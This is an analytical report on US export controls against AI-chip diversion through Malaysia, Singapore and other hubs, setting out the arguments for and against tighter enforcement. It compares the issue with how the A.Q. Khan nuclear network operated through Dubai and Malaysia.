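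Neither penalty is much of a threat to a firm that has no American assets and whose directors avoid countries that might extradite them. The other two sanctions do not require access to the firm's assets or directors. BIS can deny a firm its export privileges, which bars it from dealing in items covered by American export rules and bars everyone else from supplying it with them. If BIS believes a violation is imminent, it can issue a temporary order without hearing the firm first. It can also put the firm on the Entity List. Officials from several departments make that decision together, and they need only reasonable cause to believe the firm is acting against American security or foreign policy interests.

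Both measures work through suppliers. A server maker in Penang that lost access to Nvidia's chips, American design software and machines with American parts would struggle to find replacements, and its banks and customers might also leave. The Chinese telecoms company ZTE halted its main operations within weeks of a denial order in 2018.

The strength of the threat depends on how much lawful business a firm has to lose. Suppose a server maker earns $20 million a year in profit from products that use American chips, and a diverted shipment would bring it another $1 million. A one in twenty chance of losing a year's profit would cancel that gain. A shell company has no lawful profit to lose, so American sanctions are likely to deter established distributors and server makers far more than the traders who buy from them. Supporters can reply that every trader must get chips from someone, and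 that a distributor afraid of sanctions will ask its buyers more questions.

### One rule and a few suppliers

BIS officials, the House select committee on China and researchers at two Washington think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), have all supported stronger American enforcement against diversion. Much of their case rests on how few companies produce AI chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC makes nearly all of them, and three companies supply most of the fast memory they need. An agency that can influence those companies does not have to search containers in a dozen ports.

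BIS already uses manufacturers in this way. When a foundry makes an advanced chip for a designer that BIS has not approved, BIS presumes that the chip is a controlled AI chip for data centres unless the foundry can show otherwise. The November rule gives foundries fewer ways to do so. A Chinese designer that orders chips through a company in a third country therefore has to convince the foundry's lawyers before the chips are made.

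Applying American law in every hub also removes part of the weakest-hub problem, because the rules and penalties are the same everywhere. The chance of detection still varies with what local officers do and what they tell Washington, so the case for US enforcement is stronger for licensing, which happens before shipment, than for seizure.

Smugglers may need only weeks to move to a new hub, and the United States can change its rules faster than Wassenaar, whose 42 members have to reach consensus first. BIS filed the November rule on a Monday and it took effect that Thursday, with public comments to follow. The commerce secretary can add a country to the list of five after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

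But the same freedom lets Washington loosen controls just as quickly. Between May 2025 and November 2026 it dropped a worldwide licence requirement, opened direct sales to China and then imposed new licences on five countries. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. No other government could object. Control is also shared among agencies. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's new term for AI, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule. Central enforcement can be fast and uniform, as its supporters say, but they have to assume that Washington's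 aims will stay roughly the same from year to year.

### The Soviet gas pipeline

Foreign governments have long resented this kind of reach, and in 1982 they defeated it. The Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, Ronald Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that made equipment with American technology under licence. One such licensee was John Brown, a British engineering firm that built turbines to a General Electric design. His legal claim was close to the one behind today's foreign direct product rule.

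Even Margaret Thatcher, Reagan's closest ally, opposed the extension. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, so the United States could not use them to claim authority over whoever held them abroad. Britain forbade John Brown and several other firms to comply. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors, and a Dutch court told another American-owned firm to honour its contract. Washington issued denial orders against companies that shipped. In November, less than five months after extending the ban, Reagan lifted it in exchange for allied talks on trade with the Soviet bloc, and the pipeline went ahead.

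Defenders of US controls on foreign-made goods answer that chips are a different case. The European governments of 1982 wanted the gas and the jobs, and their firms had signed contracts before the ban and could deliver much of the equipment from what they already had. A company that loses access to Nvidia and TSMC has no comparable supplier. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the foreign direct product rule in 2020 to cut off Huawei, TSMC stopped supplying it, and Taiwan's government did not order the company to continue. Washington has also learned to make exceptions. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (BIS, 2024) extended US controls over foreign-made chipmaking equipment but exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries that BIS trusted to run their own controls.

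This is a good reply on whether companies will comply, at least while they have no alternative to American technology, but a weaker one on resentment. The November rule repeats some of what angered Europe in 1982, because it applies to data centres that signed up Chinese customers when BIS was advising that remote computing was not an export. Morrison Foerster call some of the rule's assertions about those earlier arrangements contestable. China's commerce ministry has warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Since 2021 the ministry has had the power to forbid Chinese companies to obey foreign laws of this kind, much as Britain did with John Brown.

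The hubs have so far reacted more mildly than Europe did. Singapore said that it does not condone companies using their ties to the country to evade other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with American officials (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Malaysia's home minister had said in 2024 that the country recognised only UN sanctions, but Malaysia later told its data centres to comply with the US chip rules (CNA, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). Its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, still called the restrictions "quite worrying" and asked ministers to assess their impact (Malaysiakini, 2026, *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions*).

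The Bureau of Industry and Security does not seem to think that pressure on companies will be enough. It says in the November rule that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that such countries could face import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower standing in the American control system.

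## The case against tighter policing of chip shipments

Nvidia, the Semiconductor Industry Association and some senior Trump administration officials have argued against tighter limits on selling chips to third countries, though none of them defends smuggling. They have said that few chips reach China illegally, and that licence requirements for friendly countries cost American firms sales and help Huawei. A third argument is that stopping smugglers will change little if Chinese companies can already lawfully buy or rent most of the computing power they want.

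### Two-ton servers

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Fortune reported his reasoning that the hardware was too large to smuggle easily and that customers knew the rules and monitored themselves. Nvidia's Grace Blackwell system can hold 72 AI chips and weighs nearly two tons. Fortune also reported that Nvidia had dismissed as "tall tales" a claim by the AI developer Anthropic that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and alongside live lobsters.

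White House officials made similar arguments. David Sacks, the administration's "AI czar", told a conference in June 2025 that chips came in racks eight feet tall, not in briefcases as people seemed to imagine, and that it was very easy to check that the racks were where they should be (Alper, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*, 2025). Two months later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that chip smuggling "probably gets more airtime than it should" (The National, 2025).

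A rack is too heavy for a courier to carry in a suitcase, but a freight company can move one, since a standard twenty-foot container can carry more than 20 tonnes. Smugglers can also choose smaller machines. According to Tom's Hardware, people with knowledge of the trade told reporters that smugglers prefer servers with eight chips.

Counting would be a better safeguard if someone independent of the buyer matched each machine to its serial number and checked again later. A recent American case suggests how a buyer might defeat a simple count. In March 2026, the Justice Department charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle about $2.5 billion of servers to China. The alleged methods included moving serial numbers with heat guns and setting up dummy servers for auditors, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres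 are a dead end* (2026). He pleaded not guilty.

Nvidia's own checks ran into a simpler problem at Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia. Huang told senators that staff had visited the sites and found no evidence of diversion. But according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026), they also got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look at some boxes of uninstalled chips. Nvidia's general counsel then stopped shipments to the company. An inspector can count the servers running in a data centre, but servers still in boxes are the easiest to send on.

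If chips really are easy to count, counting them is a cheap way to police the hubs, so Sacks's point supports regular end-use checks at least as much as it supports leaving buyers alone. Yet trade associations have resisted automating these checks with software that verifies a chip's location. They argued that the software must be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the Chip Security Act, a bill on such checks, could take effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replied that nobody can validate the software at that scale without first deploying it, and that chips already transmit data on their temperature and power use. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* objects to built-in controls that could disable a chip remotely. That security concern is reasonable, but software that only reports a chip's location need not be able to disable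 it.

Huang also told shareholders in June 2026 that a data centre built from smuggled products was a dead end, because Nvidia would not support or repair it. That would deter only buyers who could not run the machines themselves or find other engineers to do so. The Next Web put the grey-market price of a server with Nvidia's B300 chips in China at about $1 million, nearly double the American list price. Buyers who paid that much without getting Nvidia's support clearly thought the servers were useful, though they may have overestimated their own engineers.

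### From denial to admission

As smuggling cases accumulated, Nvidia argued less about whether chips were being diverted and more about whether diversion was profitable. In December 2025 reporters asked about claims that smugglers had built data centres to satisfy inspectors, then dismantled and rebuilt them elsewhere. Nvidia called such smuggling "far-fetched" and said it had received no tips about it, but promised to pursue any that came. That month the Justice Department announced that it had shut down a large smuggling network. After the Super Micro charges in March 2026, a spokesperson called unlawful diversion "a losing proposition", according to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026).

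Huang conceded under oath to a House committee on 1 December 2026 that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), a statement from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Democrats. The Democrats have an interest in how people read that interview, but Huang said much the same in public to the Senate Banking Committee two days later: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled," as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

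Huang still had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers did not send chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. But he also wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for a partnership between industry and government, whereas in 2025 he had presented customers' self-monitoring as a reason not to worry. Nvidia has since created two positions, chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling.

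Huang could be right that Nvidia's direct customers are honest, since a diverter can buy from a reseller two or three sales later. That would be a reason to watch resales more closely, many of which take place in the hubs. His confidence is also hard to assess. According to House Foreign Affairs Committee Republicans' *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he told Congress that he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks Nvidia had made, though others at the company presumably have the figures.

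The government also changed its position. In a joint statement on 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) disclosed that Commerce had opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024, before Sacks and Kratsios played down the risk. An open investigation does not prove diversion, and the two men may not have known of it. By the time of the statement, the administration was citing seventeen defendants in six smuggling investigations as evidence that it was enforcing the controls vigorously. *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that on the same day BIS described Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries as posing an "unacceptable risk of diversion".

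Enforcement officials had always sounded more worried about smuggling. A letter from Senator Cotton's office quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, as saying that his agency catches significant smuggling but fears it is "just the tip of the iceberg". The six investigations disprove the claim that there is no evidence of diversion, but they cannot show what share of chips is diverted, which depends on estimates of shipments that nobody caught. After the Super Micro charges, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks asked whether Huang's denials had influenced the officials who approved sales to China, according to Senator Banks's office (2026).

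### Lost markets and Huawei

The argument about lost sales does not depend on how many chips smugglers move. Nvidia made it most forcefully in January 2025 against the AI Diffusion Rule. The company said the rule "would do nothing to enhance US security" and would weaken American competitiveness, and John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, warned that it would cede markets to competitors (both quoted in Fortune, 2025). Sacks wanted American technology "to be broadly adopted [and] become the standard", according to CIO Dive.

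Suppose a Malaysian company has borrowed $100 million for a building and a power connection, and has to wait for an American licence before its chips can arrive. At 8 per cent interest, each month of delay costs it about $670,000, on top of the rent its customers would have paid. If it gives up waiting and buys from Huawei, its engineers will adapt their software to Huawei's chips, which makes Huawei the easier choice next time. Nvidia could then lose the customer for years because of a few months' delay, and Huawei would have more revenue to spend on its next chip.

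The first half of this story has some support. After BIS issued the November rule, Nvidia halted chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), citing the Financial Times's sources, reports that the company and its partners were still working out how to comply. The halt delays honest buyers as well as diverters. But it is only about ten days old, and a pause while companies study a new rule is weak evidence of how long licences will take once the system settles. The exemption for companies with American headquarters should also spare some of the larger projects.

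The second half of the argument depends on Huawei having good chips to spare. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argued in a reply to Sacks that it did not. China could not make enough AI chips for itself, so each one it shipped to the UAE or Saudi Arabia would leave one fewer at home. Beijing might still accept that loss to win a foreign customer, but Chinese AI developers would then have less computing power, which is what the American controls are meant to achieve. As for quality, Fortune (2025) reported in November that Nvidia's Blackwell chips far surpassed anything available from Chinese competitors such as Huawei. A Malaysian buyer would also take on some legal risk, because BIS had warned that Huawei probably made its Ascend chips with technology subject to American export controls.

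This reply is strong for now, but it depends on China's chip shortage continuing. If Chinese factories begin to produce good chips in quantity, a buyer in Kuala Lumpur who faces a long wait for a licence will be much more likely to turn to Huawei. BIS could reduce that risk by deciding quickly and telling applicants when to expect a decision.

Huang has extended the argument to China, saying that sales there would keep the country dependent on American technology. Beijing has been wary of that dependence. In June 2026, five months after Washington opened the way for H200 sales, Huang told shareholders that Nvidia had earned nothing from its licences and did not know whether China would allow the imports. Even if selling directly to approved Chinese buyers is justified, that does not justify tolerating unapproved sales through Malaysia.

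### What Chinese companies can get lawfully

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that wanted Nvidia's best chips could often rent them abroad instead of smuggling them home. Chinese firms have used data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand to train AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). If a company can train the same model in Johor, seizing its chips in Port Klang may only change where it trains the model. On this view, the hub's customs service would pay for the search, and the United States would gain very little.

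That argument holds only if the lawful chips are good enough, plentiful enough and available to the same users. Direct sales have not met those conditions, because they have been few and limited to chips weaker than Blackwell. Rented computing is a closer substitute, and the evidence on how widely Chinese firms use it matters more here. But a Chinese military laboratory might not want its work on a server in Malaysia, where the operator could cut it off under American pressure.

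In the same August 2025 remarks, Kratsios said fears that China could easily get round the controls by using foreign data centres were overblown, because operators could easily spot the large training runs that matter most. He promised that the United States would make sure operators checked who their customers were. If he was right, Chinese developers could not count on renting enough computing power to make smuggling unnecessary. Otherwise, access to foreign data centres was a larger gap in the controls than smuggling through ports, and the administration had to close it.

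BIS has now tried to close this gap with the November rule's limit on rented computing, which it called a "logical extension" of its controls on selling chips to Chinese companies. The argument from lawful access is therefore weaker than it was a month ago, although smaller rentals are still allowed. That argument always supported treating smuggling and renting alike, which a government could do by restricting both.

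### Why pay double?

The grey-market price makes it hard to believe that Chinese companies have ample lawful access to chips and so little reason to smuggle them. That claim was consistent with the sceptics' original view that diversion was rare, and would help to explain it. But a company that could freely rent the same machine would have little reason to pay almost half a million dollars extra for one without support. Leland Miller, of the congressional commission that monitors US-China economic and security relations, inferred from the Super Micro case that China's technology industry felt "an enormous desperation" for advanced chips.

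The price of diverted chips alone cannot show how many buyers are desperate. A few who need secrecy might pay double while everyone else rents chips. A high price could also mean that diversion is rare, since scarce goods cost more, though in that case lawful supply is not meeting demand. The Next Web attributed the high price to the crackdown on smuggling. If that is right, enforcement is already making diverted chips more expensive.

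The warning about Huawei has a similar problem. If Huawei could offer a Malaysian data centre a good alternative to Nvidia, Chinese companies could buy the same chips at home without paying smugglers. Axios reported in March that some China experts make this point. Sceptics could answer that Huawei's chips are good but too few to meet Chinese demand, but then Huawei would have few to send to Malaysia.

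The objection that has held up best is that tighter policing burdens honest buyers, which is true however many chips are diverted. This matters mainly for the choice of method. A licence requirement for a whole country delays every buyer not headquartered in the United States, whereas checks on resellers and on servers still in their boxes would affect far fewer firms. Those checks, however, require inspectors in the country and its government's consent.

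## What let the Khan network work through Dubai and Malaysia

The Khan network did business in Dubai for at least sixteen years before governments broke it up. Dubai and Malaysia may have had no law against what it did, their governments may have been able to stop it but unwilling to lose the trade, or the officials who could have inspected the shipments may not have known what was in them. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, since a new export law does little to help customs officers who lack information, and tipping them off achieves nothing if their government does not want to act.

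### From buying to selling

Khan started as a buyer. Pakistan could not openly buy an enrichment plant in the 1970s, so he ordered the parts separately, mostly from European firms. Mark Fitzpatrick's *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (2007) describes how Pakistan's agents often paid up to 50 per cent above the market price, sent two or three buyers after the same item in case one failed, and imported unfinished parts that export controls did not always cover. Fitzpatrick, who edited a study of the network for the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, counted at least 30 foreign companies and middlemen that did deals with Khan.

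The network began selling in 1987, when associates of Khan reportedly met Iranian officials in Dubai and offered them drawings, as many as 2,000 centrifuges and equipment for casting the core of a bomb. This account comes from a chronology attached to *Comments on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2007) by the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, which campaigns for stricter export controls. Iran told the IAEA that it took only drawings and some parts of two dismantled centrifuges. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2007) found this statement consistent with interviews and with what inspectors had learned about the network's purchases.

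The network also stored equipment in Dubai. Khan offered Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), but Libya decided it lacked the trained people and did not agree to buy until 1991. The Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya the next year, and much of the equipment stayed in Dubai until the network found another customer. The IAEA concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of the goods that Iran received between 1994 and 1996.

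B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, handled part of the network's business with Iran. He told Malaysian police that Khan asked him in 1994 or 1995 to send two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan on to Iran, and that he put them on an Iranian merchant ship in Dubai. The Iranians paid about $3 million in UAE currency, delivered in two briefcases to an apartment that Khan used as a guesthouse. The centrifuge parts Iran received were poor, so the network compensated it with drawings of a more advanced model at a meeting in Dubai in 1996.

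Libya came back in 1995 and became the most ambitious customer. In 1997 it received 20 complete centrifuges and parts for another 200. After September 2000 it ordered 5,000 of the advanced model and then doubled the order. That many machines could have enriched enough uranium for about ten bombs a year, according to *Nukes ‘R’ Us* (2004), an opinion article in The New York Times by Gary Milhollin and Kelly Motz of the Wisconsin Project. The network could not fill an order that large from old stock, so it contracted the work out to companies in several countries.

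### What Dubai offered

Tahir ran SMB Group, a family computer firm in Dubai. He took it over in 1985, won contracts to sell air-conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory, and met Khan and some of his European middlemen during that period, according to the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004). George W. Bush later called SMB a front for the network, but it seems to have been a real business too. That made it better cover than a shell company, because a computer trader has an ordinary reason to receive crates and send them on.

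The free zones suited this trade. Dubai opened the Jebel Ali Free Zone in 1985, and companies there needed no local owner. According to the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *Dubai*, cargo could arrive by sea, clear the zone and be loaded onto a plane within four hours. Milhollin and Motz quote the customs agency's boast that traders could move shipments through Dubai "without any hassles".

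UAE law did little to slow the network. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *United Arab Emirates Transshipment Chronology* dates the country's law on exports and re-exports of strategic goods to August 2007, and the UAE had no comparable law before then. In 2002 a trader sending machined aluminium to Libya had to give customs the usual shipping documents but did not need an export control licence. The UAE had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits what members may supply to other countries' nuclear programmes, in 1995, but it had not turned those limits into rules for traders.

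A Dubai company also gave foreign suppliers a harmless name to put on their forms. Fitzpatrick cites court documents that describe a version routed through South Africa first. Two members of the network there took legitimate orders from an innocent local company and changed the equipment listed to flow meters and other special items from Germany. The network then sent the goods from South Africa to Dubai for shipment to Pakistan's enrichment plants. A German official who looked up the South African company would have found a real firm with a history of real orders.

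Dubai's rulers almost certainly knew that smugglers used the port. In the early 1980s a German dealer sent heavy water, which some reactors need, through Dubai to India. In 1996 Germany warned its exporters that Iranian weapons buyers were using front companies there. The UAE still took eleven more years to pass an export control law, which suggests that it was reluctant to act. Some customs officers were also part of the problem. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that investigated Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes, reported that in 1998 Iraqi intelligence was bribing its way past customs inspections in Dubai. Since the Iraqis needed to pay bribes, officers there were evidently opening some cargo.

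### Sixty-six switches

One incident from 2003 would be strong evidence that Dubai was unwilling to act, if it happened as critics describe. That October, a dealer in South Africa sent 66 American-made triggered spark gaps through Dubai to Pakistan, in a deal separate from A.Q. Khan's sales. Hospitals use these high-speed electrical switches to break up kidney stones, but they can also detonate a nuclear weapon. Milhollin and Motz wrote five months later that UAE customs had let the switches go "over Washington's protests". The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *Twenty Five Years of Transshipments Through the United Arab Emirates* says that the UAE's director of customs refused an American request to detain them.

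Neither account names a source for the refusal. The Washington Times (2006) reported that members of Congress too relied on the Wisconsin Project when they used the story against the UAE that year. Yet two longer chronologies by the same group list the shipment without mentioning any request.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *South African resident sentenced for trafficking in nuclear detonators and other commodities* (2005) gives a different account. American agents learned of the order in advance, and the manufacturer agreed to disable the switches. The agents then tracked the parcel to South Africa and on through the UAE to Pakistan. They had little reason to want customs to stop a harmless parcel that they were following to its buyer. Other American officials may have asked anyway, and the U.S. government, which had troops in the UAE, might have preferred not to publicise a dispute.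 The switches certainly passed through Dubai, but only one organisation reports the refusal, so it is weak evidence about Dubai's intentions.

### A factory in Shah Alam

Tahir married a Malaysian in 1998 and became a permanent resident of the country. In 2001 he brought a business proposal to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), whose factory in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur, had about 30 permanent staff. SCOPE machined parts for vehicles and the oil industry, and its staff understood that the new parts were for oil and gas customers in Dubai. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million at the fixed exchange rate of the time. According to the factory's records, SCOPE made 14 types of component and sent them to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003.

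SCOPE hired Urs Tinner, a Swiss technician, as a full-time consultant from April 2002 on Tahir's recommendation. His father, Friedrich, had allegedly dealt with Khan since the 1980s. Tinner installed the machine tools, some of which came through his brother Marco's company, and helped run production. He took back each drawing when a part was finished, saying that he was protecting trade secrets. Many staff told police that he also erased the drawings from the factory's computer. He left in October 2003, reportedly taking the hard disk and his own personnel file.

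The metal attracted no attention either. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium tube and bar from the Singapore subsidiary of Bikar Metal, a German company, in grades that the police said were not controlled. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector who has written a history of the network, lists a memorandum based on surviving internal Bikar documents about its dealings with SCOPE in the notes to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Chapter 6*. The network had left ordinary commercial records, but no official had a reason to look at them.

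Malaysian police cleared SCOPE partly because they believed its managers. They found no document showing that the firm had sent anything to Libya, and they concluded that only Tahir and Tinner knew where the parts were going. Malaysian nuclear experts who were shown photographs of the parts said they could fit many industrial or household machines. That supports the managers' account, though an engineer who saw the drawings every day knew more than an expert with a photograph. The consultant's habit of wiping the computer might also have raised suspicion.

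The police had an awkward task, because the prime minister's son was the biggest shareholder in SCOPE's parent company. The prime minister told them to investigate "without fear or favour", according to AFP's *PM vows 'no favours' probe into son's alleged Libyan nuclear link* (2004). The police report often reads like a defence of the firm and the country. In it, the police stress that SCOPE made no rotors, the spinning parts a centrifuge needs to work, and that most of the middlemen were Europeans. Readers have to take the report's findings about what the managers believed largely on trust.

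The police also pointed out that Malaysia's Atomic Energy Licensing Act had no provision covering such parts, so SCOPE could not have broken it, whatever its managers knew. Their claim that the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers only nuclear materials was too narrow, since Article III also restricts the supply of equipment specially designed to produce them. But the treaty binds governments, not companies. In a member state of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the same order would probably have needed a licence, because the group's Trigger List includes centrifuge housings and molecular pumps, and SCOPE made 2,208 of each.

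### Five containers in Taranto

SCOPE addressed its shipments to Aryash Trading Company in Dubai. One delivery note names a different firm, Gulf Technical Industries, and police found that Tinner had redirected that consignment to a third, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory. The note is dated August 2002, four months before the first shipment in SCOPE's records, and the police did not explain the discrepancy. The network could change the recipient inside Dubai with almost no effort, and doing so made the goods harder to trace.

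Tahir then loaded five containers for Libya onto the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship. American and British intelligence officers knew about the cargo. The owner sent the ship to Taranto in southern Italy at the German government's request, and the authorities there searched it on 4 October 2003 and seized the containers. The parts were still in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo on them, so the network evidently did not expect anyone to look inside. The police list of the main items adds up to 25,442 pieces. At one casing per machine, the 2,208 casings would have been enough for just over a fifth of Libya's order.

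The seizure helped to end Libya's programme, which Muammar Gaddafi renounced that December, but the search was far from complete. Tahir told police that the ship also carried an aluminium casting and a dynamo for Libya's centrifuge workshop, and that these were not stopped. He said that two weeks later he sent electrical equipment to Libya through Dubai for a Turkish supplier, and that it arrived without trouble.

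The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004) confirmed that another container of centrifuge parts, missed by the authorities who seized the *BBC China* cargo, reached Libya in March 2004. Business Recorder reported that this shipment came from Turkey. Malaysian police thought the missed shipments made the whole operation suspicious. A simpler explanation is that the intelligence agencies knew about some shipments and not others.

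### Suppliers in countries with export controls

Missing laws in Dubai and Malaysia explain much of why the Khan network could work through them. Presenting the institute's findings to the US Congress, Fitzpatrick said that the network put its workshops and transshipment centres in countries with weak export laws, and that in some countries it broke no law at all (Fitzpatrick 2007, *Nuclear Black Markets*). Resolution 1540 was partly a response to that problem. But the network also bought from places with much stricter laws.

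The IAEA lists thirteen countries whose firms or other entities made or shipped equipment for Libya's centrifuge plant. Eight (Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, South Africa, Spain, Switzerland and Turkey) belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group by the time Libya placed its large order. The other five were Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore and the UAE. Some suppliers in the countries with stricter export controls did not know what they were selling. Malaysian police believed that others did know, mostly Europeans who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s.

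South Africa is the clearest case of a law that failed to stop the network's work. In September 2004, nine months after Libya gave up its programme, police raided a factory outside Johannesburg and found a two-storey steel system for feeding gas through an enrichment plant. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reported that the system could serve 1,000 centrifuges and was already packed in 11 freight containers. South Africa had built nuclear weapons and given them up, and it had a law against helping anyone else build them, but its officials had still missed the system.

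The network could operate partly because many individual sales were legal and penalties were rarely severe. Fitzpatrick reports that Peter Griffin, a British engineer who supplied Khan for 25 years, boasted that his shipments complied with whatever controls applied at the time.

| Person | Country | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Bakar Siddiqui | Britain | Convicted in 2001; suspended sentence and a fine |
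| Gerhard Wisser | South Africa | Pleaded guilty in 2007; 18 years, suspended |
| Daniel Geiges | South Africa | Pleaded guilty in 2008; 13 years, suspended |
| Gotthard Lerch | Germany | Convicted in 2008; five and a half years |
| Urs, Marco and Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | Convicted in 2012; 50, 41 and 24 months, with no further time in prison |
| B.S.A. Tahir | Malaysia | Held without trial from 2004 to 2008 |
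| A.Q. Khan | Pakistan | Pardoned in 2004; under house arrest until 2009 |

Siddiqui's case shows that a supplier country could stop goods before they reached a hub. In May 1999, British customs officers reportedly seized up to 20 tonnes of material, including high-grade aluminium, that he was allegedly about to ship to Dubai. But he received a suspended sentence, which was unlikely to deter others in a trade that paid well above the market price. Fitzpatrick told Congress in 2007 that only a handful of Khan's roughly 40 publicly identified associates were in prison, and that most countries did not treat export offences as serious crimes.

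Secrecy also weakened the prosecutions. Lerch's first trial collapsed in 2006 after a dispute over files that the defence had not seen. The Swiss government ordered much of the evidence against the Tinners destroyed, saying that it included nuclear weapon designs. Urs Tinner said on Swiss television in 2009 that he had tipped off American intelligence about the parts for Libya. He was later sentenced to almost exactly the time he had already spent in custody. When Malaysia released Tahir, the official who discussed the case did not say whether investigators had found him innocent (Taipei Times, 2008).

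### Years of watching

Khan's activities were public knowledge by 1979. The Washington Post named him that year and reported that he had left the Netherlands with lists of subcontractors, according to Mian (2007) in *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*. In August 1979, the Financial Times reported that Griffin had tried to buy electrical equipment for Pakistan's enrichment plant, according to a Washington Institute article by the journalist who wrote the story. Griffin was still doing business with Khan two decades later.

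Governments knew more about the network than the newspapers did. In March 2002 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee concluded that Khan was running the network through associates in Dubai and had set up production in Malaysia. Lord Butler's official inquiry into British intelligence disclosed this in 2004. SCOPE sent its first recorded shipment nine months after the assessment. The CIA and MI6 did not approach the Malaysian police until 10 November 2003, twenty months after the assessment and five weeks after the search at Taranto.

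American officials argued for years about whether to move against Khan or keep watching him, and those who wanted to wait won, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout*. They argued that an early arrest would remove only one or two dealers and warn the rest. By late 2003, the American and British governments had enough evidence to persuade Gaddafi to give up his equipment and to press Pakistan to shut Khan down. John Wolf, then a senior State Department official, called the operation "a textbook case of government doing things right". Critics replied that Khan had spent years helping countries hostile to the United States while officials waited.

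The harm from waiting depends on what the network delivered in those years. American ships and aircraft removed Libya's centrifuge parts in early 2004, many still in unopened boxes. But in late 2001 or early 2002, Libya had also received documents on how to build a nuclear weapon. The IAEA later found that much of the network's sensitive information existed in electronic form. Because anyone could duplicate these files, no seizure could recover every copy.

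Iran got its drawings and first parts in 1987 and a larger delivery in the mid-1990s, well before the British assessment of 2002. So the final period of surveillance probably did less harm than its critics suggest, at least in Iran's case. The more damaging failure came earlier, when governments knew who Khan was but left his suppliers in business.

### What each link lacked

Gaps in the law mattered least in Pakistan, where the designs came from. The country's export rules of 2000 automatically exempted agencies under the Ministry of Defence, according to NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Fitzpatrick describes official involvement that varied from state-funded purchases for Pakistan's own bomb to almost entirely private sales to Libya. Whatever its involvement, the government did not want to put Khan, a national hero, on trial and pardoned him instead.

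European countries had export control laws, and their authorities had known of some people in the network for decades. Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman, reportedly went to jail in 1985 for trying to send a high-speed oscilloscope to the UAE without a licence, and investigators believed its real destination was Pakistan. European governments could have watched such people more closely and punished them more heavily. But false end users also hid from licensing officers what they were approving, and Dubai's lack of controls made this deception easier.

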